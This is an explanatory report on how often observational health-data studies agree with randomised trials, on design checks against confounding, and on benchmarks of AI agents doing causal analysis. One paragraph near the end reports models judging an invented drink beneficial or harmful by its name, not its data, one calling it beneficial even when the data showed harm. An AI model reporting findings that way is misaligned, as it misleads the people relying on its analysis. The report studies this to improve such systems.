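An assistant is most useful when no trial exists yet. Hemkens, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and Ioannidis (2016), in *Agreement of treatment effects for mortality from routinely collected data*, looked for this situation. They found 16 questions on which a study of routine records had estimated a treatment's effect on deaths before anyone had published a trial. They then compared those estimates with 36 later trials. The observational studies gave results that were 31% more favourable on average, with a ratio of 1.31 (1.03 to 1.65).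 At that rate, an observational odds ratio of 0.70 would become about 0.92 in a trial, so most of the apparent benefit would disappear. (When deaths are rare, as they were here, an odds ratio is close to a risk ratio.)

One of the 16 questions was how long patients should take clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, after receiving a certain type of stent. The observational study linked longer treatment to 41% lower odds of death. The later trials found an odds ratio of 1.11 (0.85 to 1.45), which suggests no benefit and possibly some harm.

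The 31% figure led to a long dispute. Many of the questions compared two active treatments, so the direction of comparison was arbitrary, and Hemkens and colleagues always chose the direction in which the observational study showed a benefit. Franklin, Dejene and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *A Bias in the Evaluation of Bias* that this makes observational studies appear to exaggerate benefits even when they are unbiased. Suppose two treatments are equally good. The observational study will make one look better by chance, and this method always counts that one as the beneficial treatment. The trial's chance error is independent of the observational study's, so the trial result will usually look less favourable.

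Franklin and colleagues supported this with two further analyses. When they used the trials instead to set the direction of each comparison, the ratio fell to 0.98 (0.78 to 1.23). When they applied the original method to the first trial on each question and compared it with later trials, the ratio was 1.46 (0.97 to 2.18), so by this standard the first trials also exaggerated effects.

Hemkens and colleagues then published a correction that set the direction for each question according to which treatment was established. The corrected estimate was 1.38 (1.09 to 1.74) across 15 questions. Sterne (2018) notes in *To coin a phrase*, a commentary on the dispute, that the correction changed the direction for only three questions and that Hemkens and colleagues made those choices after seeing the data. Sterne also considers one of the three choices wrong.

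The 31% is therefore an unreliable measure of confounding, but it may still be a fair warning to people who read an assistant's reports. An assistant that compares two treatments and recommends the one that looks better is doing what Hemkens and colleagues did, so its readers should expect the advantage to shrink in a trial, whether the cause is confounding or chance.

### Cancer registries: one method applied to 141 trials

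*Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Kumar, Guss and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparisons from 141 trials cited in US treatment guidelines, using the National Cancer Database. The database analyses covered 1.3 million patients, compared with 85,000 in the trials. The study applied one standard analysis to many questions, which is closer to how an AI agent might work through a database.

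The hazard ratios from the registry fell inside the trials' intervals for 56% of questions without adjustment, 64% with propensity scores and 70% with ordinary regression, which is slightly better than RCT-DUPLICATE's 66%. But their correlation with the trials' results was only 0.26 at best. Estimates can fall inside the intervals this often despite the weak correlation because many of the cancer trials were small, with a median of 396 patients, and a small trial's interval is so wide that even a poor estimate can easily fall inside it.

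More worryingly, the registry showed a significant difference in survival for 62% to 67% of the 92 trials that found none, depending on the method. Some of these differences may be real effects that a small trial missed, but confounding is also a likely explanation. Doctors consider laboratory results and how well patients can manage everyday activities when deciding who can tolerate a harsher treatment, and the registry records neither. The analysis also measured survival from diagnosis, which can introduce immortal time bias when one treatment takes longer to complete than the other. Kumar and colleagues found no features of the trials that predicted agreement.

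### How a small average difference hides large errors

Several of these comparisons conclude that observational studies and trials agree on average, but an average can hide large errors in individual studies. The average ratio of ratios was 0.97 in the 2026 review and 1.04 in *Evaluating agreement between bodies of evidence* (2022), which compared cohort studies with trials across medicine. The average would be 1, meaning perfect agreement, even if half the studies gave ratios 1.5 times too high and the other half gave ratios 1.5 times too low.

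*Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* (Stadelmaier, Bantle and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 pairs of trials and cohort studies with yes-or-no outcomes. The ratio between the two risk estimates in a pair averaged 1.00, but the 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the ratio for a new pair would fall, ran from 0.64 to 1.56. If a cohort study found that a supplement reduced the risk of a disease by 20%, a matching trial could plausibly find anything from a 49% reduction to a 25% increase. The two types of study found effects in the same direction in only 32 of the 54 pairs.

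RCT-DUPLICATE also found almost no average difference between trials and their observational emulations, but 95% of the individual differences should lie between −0.38 and 0.39 on the log scale. For a trial result of 0.80, the emulation could have given anything from about 0.54 to 1.17. Part of that range comes from chance error in the two studies, but the whole range applies to someone reading a single finding.

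Statements that two results are "not significantly different" can also be misleading. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* (Hong, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) examined 74 pairs of pooled drug results, each comparing trials with observational studies that weren't designed to copy a trial. The difference wasn't statistically significant in about 80% of pairs, yet in 43% of all pairs one estimate was at least about 1.4 times the other. For one comparison of drugs in patients with a narrowed heart valve, the risk ratio for death was 0.82 in the trials and 0.47 in the observational studies. This pair counts as not significantly different only because both confidence intervals were very wide. In 18% of pairs, the difference was significant and the estimates pointed in opposite directions.

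### Whether the trial is the right standard

All of these comparisons treat the trial as correct, but trials also disagree with one another. EINSTEIN DVT and EINSTEIN PE used nearly identical designs to test the same blood thinner, first in patients with clots in the veins and then in patients with clots in the lungs. EINSTEIN DVT found a hazard ratio of 0.68 and EINSTEIN PE found 1.12. The second result lies outside the first trial's interval of 0.44 to 1.04, so the two trials would fail the test of estimate agreement. Their standardised difference is about 1.7, so chance could explain the gap. The emulations of the two trials gave similar results, 0.75 and 0.67, which were quite possibly closer to the truth than the EINSTEIN PE result.

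A trial and a database study may also estimate different effects. Patients in trials tend to take their drugs for longer. In three RCT-DUPLICATE trials of slow-acting treatments, typical follow-up was 24 to 36 months, compared with 4 to 18 months in the claims data, so the emulations may have missed benefits that take years to appear. The largest disagreement in the project was over IMPACT, a trial of inhalers for chronic lung disease, whose estimate was 0.85, compared with 1.13 from the claims data. Patients in the trial had to stop their existing treatment at randomisation, which can itself cause flare-ups. A doctor deciding whether to add an inhaler to a patient's current treatment faces a different choice from the one the trial tested.

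Mc Cord, Ewald and colleagues (2021) found that randomised trials which took their outcomes from routine records showed smaller benefits than traditional trials. The difference was clear for outcomes other than death. Some of the gap between trials and database studies may therefore come from using routine records to measure outcomes rather than from confounding.

These points justify some leniency towards observational studies that don't match a trial's result, but they don't remove the problem. If both studies in each pair estimated the same effect without bias, 95% of pairs would agree by standardised difference, but the observed figures are 75% and 79%. Differences between the questions studied explain part of the shortfall, but they poorly explain the results for the three placebo-controlled diabetes trials, where the team expected confounding in advance and the errors all went in the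 same direction.

### Base rates for an assistant

An assistant mostly reports positive findings, so it needs to know how often trials confirm those, and that rate is lower than the rates of agreement. In RCT-DUPLICATE, 20 emulations found a statistically significant effect. Of these, 16 agreed with their trials by standardised difference, but only 11 of the 20 trials also found a significant effect in the same direction. Some of the other nine trials narrowly missed significance. TRANSCEND, for example, found a hazard ratio of 0.92 with a confidence interval that extended just past 1, and its emulation found 0.88. Among the emulations that closely matched their trials' designs, trials confirmed 7 of 11 significant findings.

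The cancer registry did worse. Ordinary regression on its data found a significant survival difference for 88 of the 141 questions, and the trials confirmed 30 of those differences (34%).

A reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a trial will confirm a finding is therefore a little over one half for a carefully designed emulation of a drug trial, and about one third for a standard adjusted analysis of a registry. These figures somewhat understate the chance that an effect exists, because a small trial can miss a real one. They are little guide to the effect's size. In the 2026 review, only 59% of emulations came within 20% of the trial's estimate.

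These rates overstate how often trials would confirm associations that an assistant finds by searching. Of the 32 trials in RCT-DUPLICATE, 18 found a significant effect, because companies don't usually pay for large trials of unlikely ideas. The ratio of true to null relationships among those tested, which Ioannidis calls R, was probably around 1 or higher. It may be 1/100 or less for an assistant that tests every drug against every diagnosis. The emulations also compared people starting one drug with people starting another, which is usually less confounded than comparing people who take a drug with people who take nothing.

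The rate for emulations comes only from drug trials and the rate for registries only from cancer treatments, including surgery and radiotherapy, so neither applies to claims about exercise, schooling or taxes. The 2026 review covers few other kinds of intervention, since 99 of its 106 pairs concern drugs and it excluded lifestyle, educational, financial and policy interventions. The nutrition comparison covers some claims about diet, but its prediction interval is too wide to give much confidence in any one of them.

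An observational study can match a trial on one outcome but not on another in the same patients. *Cardiovascular outcomes of semaglutide and tirzepatide for patients with type 2 diabetes* (2025) emulated the SUSTAIN-6 trial and found a hazard ratio of 0.68 for its main measure of heart attacks, strokes and deaths, close to the trial's 0.74. For death from any cause, the emulation found 0.58 and the trial 1.05. The researchers suspected residual confounding, which is plausible because frailty raises the risk of dying from almost anything. An assistant that had checked its method against the main result would have had good reason to trust it, and could then have reported that the drug cuts deaths by 42%.

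New diseases are another risky case, since doctors choose treatments quickly and researchers know little about what predicts survival. For eight covid-19 treatments, *Totality of evidence of the effectiveness of repurposed therapies for COVID‐19* (2023) found that observational estimates of the effect on deaths varied widely and were consistently too optimistic compared with randomised trials. Another comparison, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that 78% of observational studies of covid-19 treatments agreed with pooled trial results. The two findings are compatible, because imprecise studies can each agree with the trials and still overestimate the benefit on average.

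## Checks that can expose confounding before a claim is reported

An assistant can often judge a finding more accurately by examining it than by relying on the average rates at which trials confirm observational findings. It should start with the design of the comparison, because design mistakes are common, fairly easy to fix and serious enough to make every later check pointless.

### Hormone therapy and heart disease

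Menopausal hormone therapy is a good test case because both the misleading cohort studies and the trial that contradicted them are well documented. The therapy relieves symptoms such as hot flushes, and women who still have a uterus take oestrogen combined with a progestin. For years, cohort studies linked it to less coronary heart disease. A 1998 meta-analysis cited in *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* found a relative risk of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.75) for oestrogen alone and 0.66 (0.53 to 0.84) for the combination.

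The US Women's Health Initiative, the trial that contradicted them, assigned 8,506 women to the combination and 8,102 to placebo. The 29% increase in coronary disease mentioned earlier comes from its first report, in 2002. According to *Menopause-associated risk of cardiovascular disease*, the final hazard ratio was 1.24 (0.97 to 1.60), which is not statistically significant. The trial therefore left some doubt about whether the combination causes harm, but its results were hard to reconcile with a one-third reduction in risk.

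Many people suspected confounding, since women who choose hormone therapy may be healthier and better off than women who don't. But Mittleman (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation*, points out that a large cohort, the Nurses' Health Study, still gave a hazard ratio of 0.68 after researchers adjusted for more than 20 factors, including smoking, cholesterol, diet and the husband's education. Mittleman doubts that the researchers missed a confounder big enough to explain the discrepancy, and instead blames the study's comparison of women currently taking hormones with women who never took them.

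### Target trial emulation

An emulation starts with a written protocol for the randomised trial that would answer the question, even if no one could run it. *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* (Hernán and Robins, 2016) lists seven elements of this protocol. The table applies them to hormone therapy and heart disease, largely following Mittleman's version.

| Element | In the trial | In the records |
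|---|---|---|
| Eligibility criteria | Postmenopausal women with no heart disease and no hormone use in the past two years | The same, using only what the records showed by the start of follow-up |
| Treatment strategies | Start combined therapy, or don't start | Women who started, and women who didn't |
| Assignment | By chance, without blinding | Adjustment for age, smoking, cholesterol and other confounders |
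| Follow-up | From assignment to heart disease, death, loss of contact or the end of the study | The same, from the matching date |
| Outcome | Heart disease diagnosed by a cardiologist | Heart disease recorded in the database |
| Causal contrast | The effect of being assigned the therapy, or of taking it as directed | The effect of starting the therapy, or of taking it as directed |
| Analysis plan | Compare the two groups | The same, with adjustment for confounders |

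Time zero is the moment follow-up starts. In a trial, patients qualify, receive their assignment and enter follow-up at almost the same time. Observational records contain no such moment, so the analyst has to choose one. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes how much the choice can matter. In a study of one type of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, an analysis that allowed immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56 (0.49 to 0.64). When the researchers copied the design of a trial, they got 1.12 (0.96 to 1.28), which was compatible with the trial's result.

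Such mistakes are common. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) reports that in a sample of 200 observational drug studies published in 2022, 70% had at least one bias that came from the design.

Some treatments have no obvious time zero. In a study of whether surgery within six months of a lung cancer diagnosis prolongs life, a patient who dies in month two without surgery fits both strategies. Counting that death only against "no surgery" would make surgery look better than it is. One solution is to copy each patient into both groups, so that the early death counts in both, and to end a copy's follow-up when the patient's treatment departs from that group's strategy. The analyst then gives extra weight to the remaining copies of similar patients to make up for those that left.

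A person can also qualify for a hypothetical trial many times. A woman who remains eligible from 51 to 65 could enter one at any age in between, so researchers often emulate a series of trials and pool them. *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a Swedish study, pooled almost 51 million entries in this way. But only 664 of the 385,952 cardiovascular events happened among women starting therapy, and the precision of the result depends mostly on those 664.

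### Why the comparison needs new users

People already taking a treatment have survived its early effects. For example, two identical groups of 1,000 women might each include 100 who are prone to heart attacks. In an ordinary year, 10% of the prone women and 1% of the others have a heart attack. One group starts a drug that raises the prone women's risk to 50% in the first year and has no effect afterwards. In that first year, the drug group has 59 heart attacks and the other group has 19.

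Now suppose a study begins in the second year and enrols only women who have not yet had a heart attack. The drug group has 50 prone women left, compared with 90 in the non-user group. The drug users' risk that year is about 1.5%, compared with 1.8% for the non-users, a ratio of 0.81. A drug that tripled the risk now seems to protect women, although the groups were identical at the start. Adjusting for the women's characteristics before they took the drug wouldn't help unless the records showed who was prone.

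A study can avoid this by comparing only people who are just starting treatment with people who aren't. That comparison also removes the need to identify "never users", which requires information from after follow-up begins. Hernán and Robins note that no randomised trial could compare current users with never users, because nobody can assign a woman to have been taking a drug for years.

In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) reanalyzed the Nurses' Health Study, comparing women who started combined therapy with women who did not. The hazard ratio was 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) over the first two years and 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) over the whole follow-up.

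The better match for the trial's 1.24 is 0.96, because 1.24 covers the whole trial. Mittleman instead compares it with 1.42, which covers only two years, and this makes the reanalysis look like a complete success. On the log scale, moving from 0.68 to 0.96 closes a little over half of the distance to 1.24. That is only a rough measure of how much the study design explained, since the old and new analyses differed in several ways at once.

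Chance could explain the remaining gap, which has a standardised difference of about 1.5. Hernán and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between the trial and the cohort to length of follow-up and time since menopause. In their data the ratio was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others, though that difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.08). Residual confounding may account for some of the gap as well. Even so, the new design removed the apparent protection and pointed to a possible early harm without adding any confounders to the model.

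Prentice, Langer and colleagues reached a similar explanation in *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease*, using the trial and an observational study that the Women's Health Initiative ran alongside it. The two studies gave fairly similar results for heart disease after adjustment for confounders and for how long women had been taking the hormones, but some difference remained for stroke.

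### Active comparators and the limits of emulation

An active comparator is another treatment for the same condition. People who start either of two blood-pressure drugs have all seen a doctor, received a diagnosis and agreed to take a pill, but people who start no treatment may differ in all three respects. Hernán and Robins warn that confounding may be especially serious when the comparison is with no treatment, as it was for hormone therapy.

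Comparing two drugs answers a narrower question than whether either one works. If both prevent strokes equally well, the comparison shows no difference, and an assistant could wrongly report that neither works. Doctors may also prefer one of the drugs for reasons such as cost, as happened with the older diabetes drugs that stood in for placebo in RCT-DUPLICATE.

Emulation is good at exposing errors in timing and in the choice of groups, but it doesn't remove confounding. In the frailty example, the useless drug would have looked effective even under a flawless protocol if the database didn't record who was frail. An emulation can also study the wrong population. Wang and colleagues describe emulations that agreed poorly with the trial, and in which 98.8% of patients were men, compared with 66% in the trial.

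### Choosing what to adjust for

Once the comparison is sound, an assistant has to decide which variables to adjust for. A causal diagram can help by showing the relevant variables, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Confounding appears as a path that runs backwards from the treatment to one of its causes and then forwards to the outcome. The aim is to block every such path by adjusting for variables along it, without adjusting for anything the treatment affects.

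| Variable X | Pattern | Example | Adjust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | treatment ← X → outcome | Frailty, when doctors avoid giving a drug to frail patients | Yes |
| Mediator | treatment → X → outcome | Blood pressure, for a blood-pressure drug and strokes | No, if the question is the drug's total effect |
| Collider | treatment → X ← cause of the outcome | Birth weight, for smoking in pregnancy and infant deaths | No |

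Babies whose mothers smoke die more often than other babies, but among babies of low birth weight, those whose mothers smoke die less often. This puzzled epidemiologists for decades. In a 2006 analysis of US births, Sonia Hernández-Díaz, Enrique Schisterman and Miguel Hernán found that the ratio of mortality in smokers' babies to mortality in nonsmokers' babies was about 1.55 overall and 0.79 among babies of low birth weight.

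Birth weight is a collider here, because smoking lowers it and so do other causes, such as serious birth defects. A small baby whose mother doesn't smoke must be small for some other reason, and that reason is often more dangerous than smoking. An analysis of only small babies therefore compares smokers' babies with an unusually sick group. An assistant that chose control variables by how well they predict death would probably include birth weight, since it is one of the best predictors.

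Adjusting only for variables recorded before treatment avoids mediators and most colliders, but an earlier variable can still be a collider between a hidden cause of the treatment and a hidden cause of the outcome.

A causal diagram can show an assistant that a planned adjustment would bias the estimate, or that the database lacks a variable it needs, but it can't reveal a common cause that nobody thought to include. Data can rule out some diagrams, but often several fit equally well. For example, if a treatment is associated with an outcome only through X, the association disappears after adjustment for X whether X is a common cause or a mediator. The assistant should adjust for X only if it is a common cause, which these statistics can't establish. If the records have reliable dates, the assistant can usually settle the question by checking whether X came before or after the treatment.

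Language models can help list possible confounders. *LLM-based Agents for Automated Confounder Discovery and Subgroup Analysis in Causal Inference* (Lee, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that read medical sources, propose confounders and pass them to experts for review. In Taiwanese insurance data on patients with acute coronary syndrome, the agents proposed confounders including high blood pressure, heart failure and diabetes.

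These suggestions are sensible, but the evidence that they reduced bias is weak. Lee and colleagues judged success by the width of the confidence intervals, which reflects only chance error. For one treatment, the width fell from 0.260 to 0.133 over three rounds. The agents also started from variables that split patients into groups with different estimated effects, but a variable can change how well a treatment works without being a confounder.

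### Negative controls

A negative control tests the analysis on a question with a known answer. The assistant keeps the same patients and adjustments but replaces the outcome with one the treatment can't affect, or the treatment with one that can't affect the outcome. If an association still appears, something other than a treatment effect is producing it.

Observational studies had found that older people vaccinated against flu were much less likely to die in winter. In 2006 Lisa Jackson and colleagues published a study of 72,527 people aged 65 and over that also looked at deaths before the flu season, when the vaccine had almost nothing to protect against. The relative risk of death for vaccinated people was 0.39 (0.33 to 0.47) before the season, 0.56 (0.52 to 0.61) during it and 0.74 (0.67 to 0.80) afterwards.

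The apparent benefit was therefore largest when there was no flu to prevent. The most likely explanation is that people close to death don't go out for a flu jab. Adjusting for diagnoses in the records moved the estimates even further from 1. These results show that this comparison couldn't measure how many deaths the vaccine prevents, not that the vaccine is useless.

Hernán and Robins suggest brain cancer or pneumonia as control outcomes for a study of hormone therapy and breast cancer. They also describe a related check that reverses the treatment. If starting hormones and stopping them both seem to lower a woman's risk, at least one of the two comparisons was probably unfair.

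A clean result on a negative control is less informative than a failure, because the control has to share its confounders with the main question and nobody can fully verify that it does. Frailty, for example, strongly affects deaths but has little to do with ingrown toenails, so an analysis of deaths that is badly confounded by frailty could still show no association with ingrown toenails. A control with few events may also miss a large bias by chance. Running many controls makes this less likely, and researchers can then use the results to correct the original estimate. An assistant should choose its controls before it sees any results, since it could otherwise keep trying controls until one came out clean.

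### Sensitivity analysis and the E-value

If confounding may remain, an assistant can ask how strong it would have to be to explain the finding. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed the E-value for this purpose in 2017. For a risk ratio RR above 1:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio below 1, the E-value formula uses its inverse. A risk ratio of 0.80 becomes 1/0.80 = 1.25, and the E-value is 1.25 + √(1.25 × 0.25) = 1.25 + 0.56 = 1.81. A hazard ratio can replace the risk ratio if the outcome is rare.

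Suppose a study finds that a drug cuts deaths by 20%. An E-value of 1.81 means that a hidden confounder could explain the whole reduction if, after the analysis's existing adjustments, it were 1.81 times as common among untreated people and multiplied their risk of death by 1.81. A confounder weaker in one respect would have to be stronger in the other, and one weaker in both could not explain the whole reduction alone.

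The E-value comes from a formula for the most bias a confounder can cause. If it is *a* times as common in one group and multiplies the risk by *b*, it can distort the risk ratio by a factor of at most:

*ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1)

If *a* and *b* are both 1.81, the factor is 1.25. If *a* is only 1.5, *b* has to be 2.5 to give the same factor. If both are 1.5, the factor is 1.125, so the true ratio could be at most 0.90 rather than 0.80, and some benefit would remain.

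The E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearer to 1 is also worth calculating, because a weaker confounder may be enough to make the finding inconclusive. If the interval around 0.80 ran from 0.70 to 0.91, that E-value would be 1.43.

The main criticism of the E-value is that it doesn't show whether such a confounder exists. Ioannidis, Yuan Jin Tan and Manuel Blum argued in 2019 that it can give false reassurance because it depends only on the size of the estimate. Two studies that both find 0.80 get the same E-value, even if one adjusted for a hundred well-measured confounders and the other only for age.

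A high E-value can be badly misleading, because confounding that exaggerates a benefit also raises the E-value. In the frailty example, frail people were four times as common in the untreated group and four times as likely to die, so frailty explained the entire apparent benefit. The unadjusted risk ratio of 0.47 still has an E-value of 3.67, which sounds reassuringly high.

The E-value also does not cover errors other than confounding. Much of the problem with the hormone therapy ratio of 0.68 turned out to be the choice of groups, which the ratio's E-value of 2.30 could not reveal. From that value, a reader might reasonably doubt that a confounder strong enough to explain the ratio had escaped notice.

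An E-value is most useful when compared with a realistic estimate of confounding. For example, if the records omit smoking, an assistant can look up how much smoking raises the risk of the outcome and how much more common it might be in one group, then put both numbers into the bias formula. If a plausible difference in smoking could explain the whole association, the assistant shouldn't report the association as an effect.

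### Triangulation

The remaining check is to answer the same question with methods that go wrong for different reasons. *Are Target Trial Emulations the Gold Standard for Observational Studies* (Pearce, 2023) is part of a debate in which critics of the target trial approach prefer a variety of designs to one ideal study. The two approaches are compatible, since an emulation can be one of the designs. Agreement between methods is weak evidence if they share a bias, as the two vitamin E cohorts probably did.

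**Sibling comparisons** compare a person who had an exposure with a brother or sister who did not, which removes much of the confounding from family background and parents' genes. In a 2024 study of about 2.5 million Swedish children by Viktor Ahlqvist and colleagues, those whose mothers had used paracetamol in pregnancy were slightly more likely to have autism, with a hazard ratio of 1.05 (1.02 to 1.08). When siblings were compared, the ratio was 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04).

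But a mother usually has some reason for taking a drug in one pregnancy and not in another, such as an infection, and comparing siblings doesn't remove confounding by that reason. It can even make that confounding worse, because siblings share so much else. Errors in the exposure records also distort sibling comparisons more and tend to hide real effects, so a null result doesn't prove that the drug is safe.

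**Natural experiments** use an event or rule that changes who gets a treatment for reasons unrelated to their health. Wales offered a shingles vaccine only to people born on or after 2 September 1933. Markus Eyting and colleagues reported in 2025 that uptake jumped from almost zero to 47% at that cutoff. People born a week apart should otherwise be much alike, but those just young enough to qualify later had fewer dementia diagnoses. The vaccine's estimated effect was a 20% relative reduction in diagnoses over seven years.

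This design fails if something else changes at the same cutoff, such as eligibility for another health programme. It also relies heavily on people near the cutoff, so its estimates are imprecise (the interval here ran from about 7% to 33%) and less informative about younger people.

**Genetic instruments** rely on people inheriting gene variants more or less at random. If HDL, the "good" cholesterol, prevents heart attacks, people with variants that raise it should have fewer. Benjamin Voight and colleagues tested this in 2012. In observational data, a standard increase in HDL went with 38% lower odds of a heart attack. The same increase due to genes went with only 7% lower odds, with a confidence interval from 32% lower to 26% higher. That interval is too wide to exclude a useful benefit, but several drugs that raise HDL have since failed to prevent heart attacks in large trials.

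Mendelian randomization assumes that the genetic variants it uses affect the outcome only through the exposure under study, but many variants affect several traits. Variants also tend to have small effects, and differences in ancestry can confound the results. Even when the method works, it estimates the effect of a lifelong difference in exposure, which may be a poor guide to the effect of taking a pill at 60.

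An assistant should state beforehand which way each method is likely to err. If one method probably exaggerates a benefit and another probably understates it, but both find a benefit of similar size, the finding is much more credible. Two null results are less convincing when both methods tend to miss real effects. For many questions, there are no suitable sibling data, policy change or gene variant to use, and the assistant should report that it could not run this check.

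### What AI systems automate and what no data can test

Agents can already do much of the work. The Mayo Clinic agent that Li and colleagues built can assemble the patient groups, assign treatments and time zero, check whether the groups match on recorded characteristics, and run the survival analysis. An investigator supplies the protocol, and people review the results. Yang, Gamalo and Fu (2025), in *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML*, add that language models can extract information from doctors' notes, which may turn an unrecorded confounder such as frailty into a recorded one. This is probably the most direct way AI can reduce confounding. An agent can also compute an E-value with one line of code and run a hundred negative controls almost as easily as one, though choosing the controls takes medical knowledge.

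Automating the steps doesn't test the assumptions behind them. *Improving the design of observational studies in orthopaedics* lists three that an emulation may need to state:

- **Positivity:** every kind of patient in the study has some chance of receiving each treatment. An agent can check this for recorded characteristics by looking for groups in which nobody received one of them.
- **Consistency:** the treatment is specific enough to have a definite effect. "Having a body mass index below 25" is not, because people get there through diet, exercise or cancer. Recognising this takes judgement more than data.
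- **Conditional exchangeability:** after adjustment, the groups differ only by chance in everything else that affects the outcome. No analysis of the same records can confirm this.

In the frailty example, if the database doesn't record frailty, a useless drug that doctors give mostly to healthy patients can produce exactly the same table as an excellent drug that they give at random. No model can distinguish the two cases from the table alone, so the assistant needs other information, such as how doctors choose patients for the drug.

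Yang and colleagues end their procedure by classifying an analysis as primary, supportive, exploratory or descriptive evidence, or as unsuitable for any causal conclusion. They say an analysis may be unsuitable when key confounders are systematically missing or when treatment has no meaningful time zero. A research assistant should be able to reach that conclusion too, and its developers should count doing so as completing the task.

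## How well AI agents analyse observational data

A causal analysis has two parts. Identification means choosing a comparison that could reveal the effect and stating the assumptions behind it. Estimation means computing the effect from the data. In the frailty example, an agent that divides 8% by 17% and reports a risk ratio of 0.47 has done the arithmetic correctly. But that comparison can't identify the drug's effect, because the database doesn't record who was frail.

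Most tests of AI agents score only the final number, so they can't show whether an error came from identification or estimation. The few tests that assess both suggest that agents are better at estimation than identification, though the newest models have improved.

### Scoring the design and the number separately

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 on 174 causal questions, each with a dataset and a description of its columns. The model had to name a research design, the treatment, the outcome and the variables to adjust for, then give an estimate and its standard error. The 139 datasets come from 73 political science papers and three textbooks.

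Nearly all the questions use one of four designs. One is adjustment for recorded confounders, which earlier sections discussed. Another is regression discontinuity, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff, as in the Welsh shingles study.

Difference-in-differences compares two groups' changes over time. Suppose smoking falls from 25% to 20% in a state that raises its cigarette tax, and from 24% to 22% in a neighbouring state that doesn't. The estimated effect of the tax is a fall of 5 − 2 = 3 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if smoking would have fallen by the same amount in both states without the tax.

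An instrumental variable, such as a gene variant in Mendelian randomization, changes who gets a treatment but has no other link to the outcome. One question in the benchmark is whether voting in one election makes people more likely to vote in the next, using data from a campaign that sent mail to randomly chosen households. Suppose the mail raised turnout by 5 percentage points in the first election and 1 point in the second. If it affected turnout in the second only by getting people to vote in the first, then voting once raises the chance of voting again by 1/5, or 20 percentage points. That figure applies only to people who voted because of the mail, so economists call it a local average treatment effect.

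The table shows GPT-5.3's results. It leaves out the benchmark's one question about a randomised trial, which the model got right.

| Design | Questions | Named the right design | Got every element right | Median error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 94% | 60% | 10% |
| Regression discontinuity | 44 | 95% | 11% | 21% |
| Instrumental variable | 22 | 86% | 36% | 50% |
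| Adjustment for recorded confounders | 40 | 40% | 30% | 4% |

GPT-5.3 named the right design for 81% of the questions but got every element right for only 38%. Its most common mistake, in 42 of the 108 answers with an error, was leaving out variables it needed to adjust for. When asked whether gender quotas in parliament change health spending, it adjusted for nothing, while the reference analysis adjusts for several characteristics of each country. It was better at avoiding harmful adjustments, such as those for mediators and colliders, which it made in only ten answers.

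Some mistakes were more basic. One study examined whether growing up with more sisters changes men's views on gender roles. The share of sisters in a family could depend on the parents in many ways. The sex of the next-younger child is close to random, so the study used it as an instrument for the share of sisters. GPT-5.3 missed this and proposed ordinary adjustment for confounders instead.

The 38% figure is probably too low. In 28 of the regression discontinuity answers, the model chose the right design but called the result a local average treatment effect, while the reference answer calls it a conditional one. Many economists also use "local" for effects at a cutoff, so the disagreement is partly about labels. Even if those 28 answers were otherwise correct, accepting them would raise the total only to 94 of 174, or 54%.

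GPT-5.3 scored poorly on adjustment. In 24 of the 40 questions, it treated observational data as a randomised trial and listed nothing to adjust for, which leaves confounding uncorrected. All 24 use data on a programme of home visits for infants. Sawarni and colleagues suggest that the word "assignment" in the questions misled the model. The model may also have recognised the programme, which was a randomised trial before researchers altered the data to create confounding. Most studies of health records use adjustment, but the benchmark tests it only on textbook examples, many of them versions of the same dataset.

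GPT-5.3's estimates were better than its designs. Its estimates fell inside the reference analysis's confidence interval 83% of the time, and only two showed a significant effect in the wrong direction. They were most accurate on the adjustment questions, even though it chose the wrong design most often there. Scoring only the estimates would have missed these design errors, which could have made the estimates badly wrong in a more heavily confounded dataset.

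### Unfamiliar data and unanswerable questions

Tests on textbook examples overstate how well models analyse real data. *CauSciBench* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues) tested older models, including GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5-mini and Grok 4 Fast, on more than 300 questions. GPT-5-mini's score for choosing the right method averaged 82 out of 100 on textbook and synthetic data but 54 on data from real publications. The models often defaulted to ordinary regression. For a question about how education affects earnings, that would mean comparing people with more and less schooling, who may also differ in ability and family background. The reference analysis instead uses whether there was a college nearby as an instrument.

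The wording of a question also affects performance. Du and colleagues tested ten models, and the best, o4-mini, averaged 43% when it could run code. It scored 57% when told the confounder and asked to adjust for it, but 33% when asked only whether the treatment affects the outcome. A person who needs help with confounding is more likely to ask the second kind of question.

Du and colleagues also gave three models data on an invented drink and changed only its name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged it beneficial when it was called HealthPlus and harmful when it was called UltraSugar, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged it beneficial every time, even when the data showed harm. All three models are now old, but developers could easily repeat the test with the names of real drugs and foods.

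*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve much newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, GLM 5.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each task combines an invented story with a dataset generated from a known causal model, so the true effect is known and no model can have memorised it. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, irrigation increases soil erosion, and the soil's unmeasured permeability affects both irrigation and erosion. Some questions have no answer, and the correct response to those is to decline.

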